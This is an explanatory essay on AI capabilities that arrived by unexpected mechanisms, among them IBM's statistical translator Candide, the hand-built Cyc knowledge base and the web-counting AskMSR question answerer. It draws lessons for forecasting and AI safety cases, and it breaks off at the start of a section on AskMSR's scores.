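# AI capabilities that arrived by unexpected routes, and what they mean for safety planning

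## What it means to foresee how a capability will arrive

An artificial intelligence (AI) capability is something a system can do, measured by its results on a task such as translating a sentence, answering a factual question or finding a security flaw in a program. The mechanism is the method or internal process by which the system acquires or uses that capability. Since about 1990, several important capabilities have arrived through mechanisms that most specialists at the time seem not to have expected, or as side effects of training for something else. They range from statistical translation between languages to the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026 that does part of its reasoning without writing it down.

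This history matters for AI safety because safety planners usually assume that a capability will arrive by a particular route. To prevent a dangerous capability or notice it early, they have to decide what to restrict and what to measure, and both choices depend on how they expect it to arise. The expected route is the mechanism that most specialists of the time thought a capability would require. If the capability arrives by another route, planners may be restricting or measuring the wrong things.

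### Whether, when and how

A technology forecast usually combines several predictions. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* (2010) includes a definition of forecasting that lists invention, timing and characteristics separately. For an AI capability, the useful predictions to separate are whether it will arrive, when it will arrive, and by what mechanism.

Suppose an engineer predicts in 1995 that by 2010 a computer will identify birds from recordings of their songs, using rules about pitch and rhythm written by ornithologists. A program that can do this appears in 2011, but it uses no rules from ornithologists. Its makers trained it on half a million recordings that hobbyists had posted online, labelled with the bird's name. The engineer was right about the capability and only a year off on the date, but wrong about the mechanism. A colleague who predicted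 that a program would learn from recordings, but not before 2040, was right about the mechanism but far off on the date. A sceptic who said no machine would ever do it was wrong about the capability, though perhaps right that written rules would never be enough.

Suppose a conservation agency had worried that egg thieves would use such a program to find rare nests. Trusting the engineer, it asked ornithologists not to publish their song rules for the rarest species. This would have achieved nothing, because the program needed recordings, and those were on hobbyists' websites. Even a perfect forecast of the program's arrival date would not have helped. The agency would also have missed that a program trained on whole recordings, unlike one built from song rules, may pick up background insects and traffic and use them to guess where somebody made a recording.

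Forecasts of mechanism are harder to score than forecasts of dates, because people can describe a mechanism coarsely or finely. If the engineer had said only that the computer would "compare patterns of sound", she would have been right, but the agency couldn't have used her forecast. A sensible forecast is detailed enough to distinguish between mechanisms that would require different plans. The agency needs to know whether the computer will use rules or recordings, but it doesn't need to know the make of the computer.

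Much of the published record concerns when capabilities will arrive, and forecasters have often expected slower progress than occurred. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic subjects. Forecasters expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites experts who gave even odds that AI models would score 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier. Longer-range estimates also change considerably. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation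 RAND mostly drafted by language models under human direction, describes a large expert survey on when machines will outperform people at every task. The median date was 2047, 13 years sooner than in a survey one year earlier.

A forecast can get a capability's arrival date wrong because it assumes the wrong mechanism. Extending a past trend requires no view about mechanism, as long as whatever drove the trend stays the same. The National Academies caution that extrapolation becomes much less reliable if those drivers change substantially, and that a forecaster who relies only on historical data is open to surprise from rapid or nonlinear developments.

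Yet experts' views about mechanism and their views about dates may be largely unrelated. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies from 549 invitations. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could tick several, and 47.9% ticked cognitive science, 39.6% artificial neural networks, 35.5% large datasets and 21.3% logic-based systems. The median estimate of the year by which such a machine would have a 50% chance of existing was 2040. When asked for the year by which they would be 90% sure, 16.5% ticked "never".

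The questionnaire covered whether, when and how, and Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. That is odd if people based their dates on a worked-out route. The sample was small, and two of the four groups came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise, so the missing correlation is weak evidence, but it is still a reason not to assume that someone with a confident date has a mechanism in mind.

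### How a language model gets its abilities

Most of the recent surprises concern language models. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between units (the weights). In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, developers feed the network very large amounts of text and have it predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

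The network gives every possible next token a probability. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Training then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The formula has no terms for grammar, arithmetic or law, but training tends to strengthen any internal process that lowers the penalty, whether or not anyone intended it.

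Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user wants. Developers then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on chosen examples of good answers or of material from a particular field. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards whatever earns reward. The reward may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code runs. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and reinforcement learning can make those steps more effective.

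Scaling means enlarging the inputs to this process (weights, text and computation) while leaving the recipe much the same. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training computation for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year, which would multiply it by roughly 3,000 in five years. They also describe a newer kind of scaling, in which a finished model spends more computation on each answer, mostly by producing longer chains of thought. In debates about the future, "scaling" can also mean a forecast about mechanism, a bet that more of the same will bring new capabilities without anyone designing them.

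Training of this kind changes what developers can know in advance. The builders of a bridge know what load it should carry because they designed it for that load. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover an AI model's capabilities after training rather than specifying them beforehand. They discover them by testing the model, and they can only run the tests they think of.

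### Why the mechanism matters to a safety case

Engineers in dangerous industries have long had to justify their systems before running them, usually with a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to introduce safety cases formally, in 1965. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Several AI developers now refer to safety cases in their published safety policies.

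A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot help an untrained person break into a company's network". Evidence establishes the relevant facts, such as test results showing that the model failed all fifty break-in tasks it was set. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here, it would depend on the fifty tasks resembling real break-ins and on the testers having tried hard enough for failure to indicate inability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that a safety case must state its assumptions and its scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument is valid.

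An argument that a system lacks a capability often rests on an unstated assumption about how the capability would arrive. If a system fails at a task by one route, that is weak evidence that it would fail by another. Bengio and colleagues report that language models' performance at adding large numbers jumped once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as the models grew. A test that asked only for immediate answers would have accurately recorded a failure under those conditions, but it would have been a poor guide to what the same model could do when prompted differently. This is one reason why, as Bengio and colleagues say, it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given task.

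Regulation can have the same weakness. Some rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation, which made sense while capability came mainly from larger training runs. If developers can raise capability by using more computation for each answer, a model may become more dangerous while staying below the threshold. Some kinds of safety argument, however, depend far more than others on how a capability arrives.

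### Four questions for a capability that has arrived

To learn from a past surprise one has to know exactly what the surprise was. Four questions help:

1. What route did specialists expect, and which specialists expected it?
2. What route delivered the capability?
3. Who had foreseen that route?
4. What would a plan built on the expected route have missed?

A claim about which route a field expected needs evidence from the time, because even then people misjudge what their colleagues believe. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They asked respondents for their own opinions and for guesses about their colleagues' opinions. Respondents guessed on average that 47% would agree that scaled-up versions of existing techniques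 would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They underestimated how many thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax, would be necessary for some important problems; half thought so.

A history of 2022 based on that year's public discussion would describe a field evenly divided over scaling, but only about 17% of the surveyed researchers who took a side agreed that scaling would solve every important problem. The survey counted answers from 327 researchers, only about 5% of those eligible, and many had heard of it through Twitter. A person can also doubt that scaling will solve every important problem and still expect it to solve a particular one, so the 17% does not translate directly into a forecast about any single capability.

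Specialists have recorded similar expectations about capabilities still to come. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* covers a survey of 475 people for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. It also reports that 60% expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic, meaning that they would operate on explicit symbols and rules. These are dated forecasts of mechanism, which later readers will be able to check.

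When a capability arrives by a surprising route, people often say that nobody predicted it, which may be false. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forum essay, notes that early discussions of AI risk dwelt on whether a powerful system could escape from confinement. Its writer knew of no one who had highlighted the possibility that companies would connect increasingly capable systems to the internet for profit. A commenter replied with publications from 2015 and 2018 that had discussed those financial incentives. The 2018 publication was chapter 22 of a book, and another reader admitted to having bought the book but never seen the chapter.

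It is just as easy to give forecasters too much credit, because over enough years somebody will have mentioned almost everything. By the same essay's reasonable standard, a person highlighted a scenario if they described it in enough detail to single it out and gave it a probability high enough to matter. The 32.5% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents who ticked methods "currently completely unknown" therefore did not foresee any particular route, but they were right to allow for an unexpected one, which is also useful.

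What the planners should have done differently depends partly on whether a good forecast of the route existed. If one did and they had not read it, wider reading would have helped. If none existed, they needed a plan that would still work if the capability arrived by a route they did not expect.

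## Translation learned from counts of words in parallel texts

Translation was one of the first uses proposed for electronic computers. For about forty years, most researchers thought that a computer would need dictionaries, grammars and, for difficult sentences, some way of recording what the words mean before it could translate well. Around 1990, a group at IBM came close to the best commercial system with a different method. Its program learned how French and English words correspond from about two million pairs of sentences that people had already translated.

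### Dictionaries, grammars and meaning

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated a few dozen Russian sentences into English, using about 250 words and six rules of grammar. Newspapers across the United States covered it. Early researchers relied on dictionaries partly because their computers had too little memory for anything elaborate, and because American linguists of the time had neglected syntax and almost ignored meaning (Hutchins, 1995, *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*).

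The results disappointed the government agencies funding the work. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, led by the engineer J. R. Pierce, reviewed the field and concluded in its report, ALPAC (1966), that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and twice as expensive, and that no useful system was in prospect. The committee preferred to support linguistics research and better aids for human translators. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and made an interest in machine translation almost shameful.

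Work on rule-based translation continued anyway. Systran, a commercial system that grew out of the Georgetown project, found customers who would accept rough translations. In *Machine Translation*, a short history of the field, Hutchins describes a revival in the 1980s, mostly with "transfer" systems. A transfer system analyses the grammar of the source sentence, converts that structure into one suited to the target language, and then produces the words. More ambitious "interlingual" systems tried to translate through a representation of meaning independent of any particular language.

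Both kinds needed people to write down a great deal of knowledge. Knoblock gathered the views of four researchers in *Statistical versus knowledge-based machine translation* (1996). One of them, Eduard Hovy, estimated that a language such as English needed a vocabulary of 120,000 words or more, and that a person could write only a handful of detailed entries or rules in an hour.

There is good evidence that specialists had dismissed the statistical approach. In 1988 an anonymous reviewer for COLING, a leading conference on computing and language, told the IBM group that the field had universally recognised the idea as mistaken by 1950. This was only one hostile reviewer, but Yorick Wilks, a British researcher who had worked on translation since the 1960s, described a similar attitude. In *Corpora and Machine Translation* (1993), he recalls learning as a student that statistical translation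 was "firmly locked away in the attic", and says that IBM had done better than many sceptics believed possible.

### How Candide chose a translation

IBM called its program Candide. Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, describe it in its fifth year of development. It translated French into English, and its design starts from a deliberate fiction: somebody first composed the French sentence *f* in English, as a sentence *e*, and a noisy channel then turned the English into French. The program has to recover the most probable original. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of any candidate:

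P(*e* | *f*) = P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*) / P(*f*)

The vertical bar means "given". Since the French sentence is fixed, P(*f*) is the same for every candidate and can be dropped. Candide therefore looks for the English sentence *e* that maximises

P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*).

The first factor is the language model, which measures how likely the sentence is as English. The second is the translation model, which measures how likely that English is to have produced this French. The system translates from French to English but estimates the probability of the French given the English, because each factor can then compensate for the other's weaknesses. For example, the translation model does not need to be accurate about English word order, because the language model will give a jumbled sentence a very low score.

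Candide's basic language model estimated the probability of each word from the two before it, by counting how often that sequence of three words (a trigram) occurred in a large body of English. The training text contained 75,349,888 different trigrams, and 71% of them occurred exactly once, so a new sentence in good English was likely to contain some that were not in it. A single trigram with a count of zero would give the whole sentence a probability of zero. To avoid this, Candide combined the trigram frequencies with those of word pairs and single words, and added a small probability for every word.

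The translation model depended on alignment, meaning a set of links between each French word and the English word that gave rise to it. Nobody had marked these links in the training text, so the program had to infer them. The IBM group built five models of increasing complexity:

- Model 1 considers only which words translate which.
- Model 2 adds the positions of the words in the two sentences.
- Model 3 adds "fertility", the number of French words that an English word produces. *Not*, for example, usually produces two, *ne* and *pas*.
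- Model 4 lets the pattern of movement depend on the class of word, using about 50 classes that another statistical procedure had found.
- Model 5 stops the program from wasting probability on impossible arrangements, such as two French words in the same place.

### Two rounds of training by hand

The program could estimate the translation probabilities by counting if it had the alignments, and it could work out the likely alignments if it had the probabilities, but it starts with neither. It therefore uses expectation-maximisation, which begins with a guess at the probabilities, uses that guess to weight the possible links between words, re-estimates the probabilities from those weights, and repeats.

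Model 1 can do this with a corpus of two sentence pairs, *the dog* / *le chien* and *the cat* / *le chat*. The full model also allows French words that come from no English word, but this example leaves them out. The probability that *dog* translates as *chien* is written t(*chien* | *dog*). The corpus has three French words, so every such probability starts at 1/3.

In **round one**, *chien* in the first pair could have come from *the* or *dog*. The two are equally probable so far, so each gets half the credit. The same goes for *le*, and for both French words in the second pair. *The* gets 1/2 for *le* from each pair, which makes 1, plus 1/2 for *chien* and 1/2 for *chat*, for a total of 2. Dividing by that total gives t(*le* | *the*) = 1/2, t(*chien* | *the*) = 1/4 and t(*chat* | *the*) = 1/4. *Dog* gets 1/2 for *le* and 1/2 for *chien*, so each of those probabilities is 1/2. *Cat* works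 the same way with *le* and *chat*.

In round two, the probability of *chien* is 1/4 from *the* and 1/2 from *dog*, so *the* gets 1/3 of the credit for it and *dog* gets 2/3. The two words still split the credit for *le* evenly. Across both sentence pairs, *the* now has 1 for *le*, 1/3 for *chien* and 1/3 for *chat*. Dividing by the total of 5/3 gives new probabilities of 3/5 for *le* and 1/5 each for *chien* and *chat*. *Dog* has 1/2 for *le* and 2/3 for *chien*, and dividing by the total of 7/6 gives 3/7 for *le* and 4/7 for *chien*.

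| Translation probability | Start | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| *le*, given *the* | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| *chien*, given *the* | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| *le*, given *dog* | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| *chien*, given *dog* | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| *chat*, given *dog* | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Further rounds raise the probabilities that *the* translates as *le* and *dog* as *chien* until both are practically certain. The program uses no grammatical categories such as article or noun. It matches *le* with *the* because they appear together in both pairs, which leaves *dog* as the match for *chien*.

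One can check that the fit improves. Apart from a constant for sentence length, Model 1 gives *le chien* this probability given *the dog*:

1/4 × [t(*le* | *the*) + t(*le* | *dog*)] × [t(*chien* | *the*) + t(*chien* | *dog*)]

This comes to 0.111 at the start, 0.188 after one round and 0.198 after two, and it approaches 0.25 with further rounds. Expectation-maximisation never makes the fit worse, but in the more complex models it can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Model 1's form rules this out, so the IBM group trained it first and started each later model from the final values of the previous one.

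Model 1 gives *le chien* the same probability whether the English is *the dog* or *dog the*, so the system relies on the language model to choose between them.

The real corpus had 2,205,733 sentence pairs, mostly from the Hansards, the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in both English and French. Training took about 3,600 processor-hours on fifteen workstations. The program learned, for example, that *starred* corresponds to *marquées d'un astérisque* ("marked with an asterisk"). Mitchell, in *Whether Something Works*, a history of this period, traces this pairing to a parliamentary convention for marking questions. The pairing was correct, but it came from the habits of one institution's translators and would have been little help in translating a restaurant review.

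Candide could not try every possible English translation of a new sentence, so it built candidates from left to right, kept the best 140, tried changing single words in them, and rescored everything with slower and better models. Only 5% of the errors arose because this search missed the highest-scoring sentence. In the rest, the models gave a wrong translation the highest score.

### How well it translated

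The American defence research agency ARPA (also known as DARPA) paid for Candide and two rival projects. It had their output scored from 0 to 1 for fluency, which measured how well formed the English was, and for adequacy, which measured how much of the original meaning it contained. The 1994 paper gives Candide's results beside those of Systran and of people who used Candide's output as a first draft.

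| | Fluency 1992 | Fluency 1993 | Adequacy 1992 | Adequacy 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| People assisted by Candide | 0.819 | 0.838 | 0.837 | 0.850 |

People translating without the program scored between 0.83 and 0.84. In 1993, translators using it took about 63% as long as those working without it, with no loss of quality. On its own, Candide wrote better English than Systran but lost more of the meaning, and both programs were far less fluent than a person. In IBM's internal test of 100 Hansard sentences of at most 15 words, Candide translated 45 correctly in 1992 and 62 a year later. These sentences came from the same source as its training text, so they were easier for it than most.

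Wilks, writing before these figures were public, said that Candide had done significantly worse than Systran in ARPA's tests and was less consistent from text to text. The table supports him only on adequacy, where the gap shrank from 0.111 to 0.073 in a year. Wilks also says that Systran's French–English version had reached about the same level after three or four years of work, so it is less remarkable than it looks that IBM nearly caught up in five years with a system that had taken thirty.

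Another complication is that the 1993 scores belong to a statistical system with a fair amount of grammar added. Candide had earlier worked on raw French and English, but by then it first converted both into simplified forms, reducing verbs to infinitives with a tense marker and translating names and numbers by rule. It also rearranged *my aunt's pen* to resemble the French *le stylo de ma tante*. Wilks thought the added grammar mattered a great deal.

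### Wilks's ceiling

The theme of a 1992 conference in Montreal was the quarrel between "empiricist" and "rationalist" methods. According to Mitchell, Robert Mercer of IBM gave a keynote asking whether rule-based translation was a cargo cult or just snake oil. Wilks replied with a keynote that he later published as *Stone Soup and the French Room* (1994). The meeting ended with a mock medieval disputation in which the speakers had to defend the approach they did not practise. Kenneth Church, who worked on statistical methods at AT&T, defended the rationalists and complained that the empiricists' "wrong answers are quite cheap".

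The practical differences were smaller than the titles suggest. IBM's own paper at the conference described a series of grammatical adjustments and treated any that improved performance as good. Most participants already expected future systems to combine the approaches.

"Stone soup" comes from the tale of a traveller who claims to make soup from a stone and then talks the villagers into adding vegetables. Wilks charged that statistics were IBM's stone. By his account, the purely statistical system had stalled at translating about 40% of sentences acceptably, and IBM had then added word-ending tables, word senses and other linguistic resources to improve the results. He took this as a sign that pure statistics had a natural ceiling, and gave several reasons to expect one.

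A trigram model connects only words within a three-word span, and Wilks thought that even a four-word span would need too much computing. A ten-word sentence already took Candide an extra hour. Few language pairs had parallel texts comparable to the Hansards. Some sentences also seem to require knowledge of the world. Wilks's favourite example was "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall". A Spanish translator must choose between masculine *varios* and feminine *varias* for "several", and gets it right by knowing that people who are shot at tend to fall. Wilks could not see how any serious statistical method would make the right choice.

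He was right about Candide as it was then. According to IBM's own description of the system, the group added grammar because it helped, and trigrams miss important connections. He was also right that the supply of translated text would limit which languages could benefit.

Wilks mistook a limit of three-word windows and the computers of 1993 for a limit on learning from text in general. He partly recognised this, granting that any phenomenon would leave statistical traces in a large enough corpus. He remarked that generating whole novels would be trivial if word chains 75,000 words long were possible, but he thought such chains hopelessly impractical. Current language models can process texts longer than that, though by a method quite unlike a table of word chains, and they usually get sentences like the one about the soldiers right. Wilks also asked whether anyone could really imagine summarising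 a text or answering questions by purely statistical methods, and language models now do both.

The linguistic components that Wilks considered essential did not last either. Later neural systems translate better than any of the hybrids did, without word-ending tables or hand-written grammar. Wilks also held that good translation needs internal representations of structure and meaning. That may still be true, since researchers who examine neural networks find patterns in them that correspond to grammar. If those patterns count as such representations, he was wrong only to think that people would have to supply them or at least design the method of deriving them.

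The forecasts that Knoblock collected in 1996 went wrong in much the same way. Hovy predicted that every serious system would be a hybrid, and that large knowledge bases would eventually become central. Sergei Nirenburg, who favoured knowledge-based methods, expected statistical methods to fail because language is open-ended, and thought fashion would swing back, as it seemed to do every thirty years or so. Church declined to bet. Nirenburg came closer when he mentioned a less comfortable possibility, that rule-based translation might go the way of the chess programs that relied on knowledge of strategy and kept losing to programs that had little.

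Mitchell has a different objection to the claim that statistical methods won. She argues that ARPA's evaluators made success easier by comparing machines with other machines, and that researchers deliberately looked for users who would put up with poor translations. This fairly describes how the technology found a market in the 1990s, but it does little to explain why the translations later improved.

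### Who had seen it coming

Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, had described this approach forty years before IBM used it. In 1947 he wrote to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that he liked to think of a Russian article as English "coded in some strange symbols". Wiener thought the idea premature. Weaver (1949) developed it anyway in *Translation*, a memorandum that helped start the field. He proposed determining the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at the *N* words on either side of it, asked how large *N* would have to be, and called for statistical studies of language as a necessary first step.

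But Weaver thought the "most promising" approach was to translate through a structure common to all languages, which is close to what the interlingual systems of the 1980s attempted. By the earlier standard of detail and serious probability, he deserves perhaps half credit.

Speech recognition researchers had the strongest grounds for expecting statistical translation to work. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) gives the history. IBM started a speech group in 1972 because it feared that computers were becoming so fast that customers would stop needing faster ones, and it expected speech recognition to use a lot of computing. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, soon took charge of the group. His recogniser chose the string of words *W* that maximised P(*W*) × P(*A* | *W*), where *A* was the recorded sound. In the mid-1980s he and Mercer discussed other uses for the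 method on their after-lunch walks, and came up with machine translation and the stock market. They began work on translation in 1987, using the same formula with different variables.

They also needed translated text, and they were lucky to get it. The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, says that IBM received the Hansard data when its researchers had a theory but no way to test it, and that Canadian translation researchers were later shocked to hear what IBM had done with it. Jelinek calls the 1988 COLING review a rejection, but the conference evidently took the work in the end, since Mitchell says IBM presented it there. Koehn (2009), in *20 Years of Statistical Machine Translation*, dates the approach from the COLING paper.

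Jelinek is best known for saying that every time he fired a linguist, his speech recogniser improved. He apparently said something like this at a workshop in 1988, but the wording varies. *very sad news* (2010), a blog post on his death, contrasts the popular version with a milder one in a standard textbook, where the recognition rate goes up when a linguist "leaves the group". The post adds that in his 2009 award speech, Jelinek more or less denied that such a thing had ever happened.

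The printed speech mentions no firings. IBM's managers initially lent the speech group three linguists, who later returned to their own department. One of them, Stan Petrick, had promised to "just make a little grammar" for ordinary English but never did, so the group turned to trigrams. The recogniser improved over the years, but the group was also changing its methods and its task, and nothing in Jelinek's account suggests that the linguists' departure caused the improvement.

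Although Jelinek led the statistical camp, he had expected linguistics to contribute more than it did. He says his group felt "sure" that a grammatical model would beat trigrams, and in 1987 it commissioned a large collection of parsed sentences to build one. Liberman (2010), in *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics*, remembers that his favourite word for models of the trigram type was "moronic", and took it as a challenge to himself and everyone else to do better.

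The signs were visible outside translation research. IBM's speech group taught its methods in public courses in Italy in 1980, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1983 and in Austria in 1986. A planner who followed only translation research would have missed all of them. A planner who measured progress by the size of dictionaries and the number of grammar rules would have seen no sign of IBM's work until the translations appeared.

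After the ALPAC report, the American government cut its budget for machine translation research, which would have seemed the obvious step to anyone who wanted to delay the technology in 1970. The cut held back rule-based work in the United States. Meanwhile, the statistical method matured in speech recognition, largely at IBM's expense, and the translated text it needed was accumulating in the published proceedings of the Canadian Parliament.

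### After Candide

Mercer and his colleague Peter Brown left IBM in 1993 for Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund, but other researchers took up their methods. From about 2000 they moved from single words to phrases. A phrase-based system stores translations for short strings of words, so it can translate *marquées d'un astérisque* as a unit. Google launched a free statistical translation service in 2006, when rule-based systems were still competing with statistical ones. Koehn (2025), in *20 Years of WMT*, a history of the field's annual open contest, recalls an "early battle of methods" that year between Systran and several statistical designs, and in his survey from 2009, researchers were still comparing the two approaches.

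Neural networks displaced both. In 2014 several groups trained a single network to read a sentence in one language and write it in another. Such a network estimates P(*e* | *f*) directly, instead of using Bayes' theorem to combine separate language and translation models. A mechanism called attention lets it give more weight to some source words than others as it chooses each new word, roughly as alignment did in Candide. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016. A year later its researchers introduced the transformer, a network built around attention, and tested it mainly on translation. Nearly all current language models are based on the transformer.

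Those models then took over translation as well. GPT-2 could translate a little in 2019, and GPT-3 could do rather better in 2020, although OpenAI had trained neither to translate. By 2024 large language models, some general-purpose and some tuned for translation, were leading the annual contest in most language pairs, and they led again in 2025.

In 2026 general chatbots translate text, among many other tasks. Their translations of ordinary letters and news stories between widely used languages are usually good enough to read without correction, but literary and legal texts still need a careful human editor. Quality is lower for languages with little published text. General models have eased the problem that Wilks raised in 1993, because they learn mostly from text in one language at a time and need far fewer translated pairs than Candide did. However, they still need a lot of text, which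 many of the world's languages do not have.

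## Questions answered by searching text instead of reasoning over stored facts

For decades, many AI researchers thought that a computer would need a large store of facts to answer general questions, that people would have to write most of them down, and that the computer would then reason from them by logic. But the first programs to answer a wide range of factual questions well relied mainly on searching text that people had written for each other. The best known is IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Ten years earlier, a much simpler program had got surprisingly far by counting phrases on web pages.

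### Cyc's hand-written common sense

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. The "expert systems" of the time applied hand-written rules in a narrow field, such as medical diagnosis, and failed on problems their builders had not foreseen. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, blamed this on a lack of common sense, meaning the knowledge an encyclopedia's author assumes every reader has. One of their examples is "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader concludes that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death, though neither fact is stated.

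They planned to encode about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with the common sense behind each. A larger staff would then add the other 30,000 or so, mostly by copying the entry for something similar and editing it. They estimated about 150 person-years of data entry, at one paragraph per person per day, and thought there was "no way to finesse this".

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which Lenat wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, shows how Cyc works out whether a person is smiling as they watch their daughter take her first step. The program provisionally assumes that the person is not smiling and combines its rules until it reaches a contradiction. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and people are happy when someone they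 love accomplishes something significant. Happy people smile, which contradicts the assumption, so Cyc concludes that the person is smiling.

The program can print the whole chain as its explanation. But each rule is only usually true, so the chain is a strong argument rather than a proof. If an argument needed six independent rules that each held 95% of the time, all six would hold only about 74% of the time.

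Lenat's forecasts for Cyc were specific enough to check. Cyc had about half a million entries in 1989. *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989) forecast ten times as many by mid-1990 and ten times as many again by the end of 1994. Lenat expected that at roughly that point it would become more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly on its own, including from online texts. He jokingly answered the title's question with "September 1, 1994".

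Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported about a million handwritten axioms after about 100 person-years of work, and said the project was still moving towards that transition. The counts are hard to compare with the 1989 forecast because Cyc's format had changed and one general rule can replace many specific ones. For instance, a single rule about biological classification spared the staff from writing on the order of a hundred million separate facts, such as that mice are not moose. But the forecast about learning was wrong. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* presented Cyc as finally ready for practical use. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the final tally at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and says that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came.

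Most AI researchers never tried anything on the scale of Cyc, so it would be unfair to treat it as the plan of the whole field. Lenat himself said that he started with little chance of success but saw no alternative. More researchers shared his premise, and the 1985 article quotes John McCarthy, a founder of AI, calling a better understanding of common sense the key problem facing the field.

Lenat also wrote in 1995 that statistics and word frequencies could not settle what a pronoun refers to in some sentences. He gave a pair in which the police arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". A reader knows at once whom "they" refers to in each. Wilks had made a similar argument about translation two years earlier. Current language models usually get pronouns like these right.

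### AskMSR and the repetitive web

In 1985 Lenat and his colleagues considered using an online encyclopedia directly and concluded that it "would be of little use", because the AI of the time could extract practically nothing from raw text. This was a sound judgement for a single encyclopedia. Brill, Dumais and Banko explain in *An Analysis of the AskMSR Question-Answering System* that a small source probably gives an answer only once, perhaps in words quite unlike the question's. But the web repeats popular facts thousands of times, so some page is likely to use almost the same words as the question.

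They and others at Microsoft Research built AskMSR to exploit this. Most question-answering systems of the time analysed grammar, recognised names and consulted dictionaries of word meanings. According to Banko, Brill and colleagues, in *AskMSR*, recent results in language processing had suggested that simply using more data could improve accuracy significantly. The program has four steps:

1. It rewrites the question as fragments of a likely answer. "Where is the Louvre Museum located?" becomes "the Louvre Museum is located", "the Louvre Museum is in" and so on, plus a loose search for pages that contain the main words anywhere. The exact phrases get higher weights.
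2. It sends each version to a search engine and collects the short summaries that come back. It extracts every sequence of one, two or three words, and scores each by adding up the weights of the searches that found it, counting it once per summary.
3. It works out from the question what kind of answer to expect and adjusts the scores with 15 simple hand-written filters, which look for features such as digits or capital letters.
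4. It joins overlapping phrases into longer ones.

Suppose the exact searches have weight 5 and the loose search has weight 1. The exact searches return two summaries, "the Louvre Museum is located in Paris France" and "the Louvre Museum is in Paris". The loose search returns three that mention hostels, one of which also contains "in Paris" and another "museums". Suppose too that the filter for this question doubles the score of any phrase with a capital letter. The main candidates then score as follows:

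| Candidate | Sum of weights | After the filter | After joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| in Paris | 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 | 22 | *in Paris France*, 22 |
| Paris France | 5 | 10 | absorbed above |
| hostels | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| museums | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These weights and summaries are invented, but the real program also ranked "in Paris France" first, with 59%, followed by "museums" with 12% and "hostels" with 10%. It had no map and no entry for France. It would also have returned a wrong answer if enough pages had repeated it.

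### How AskMSR scored

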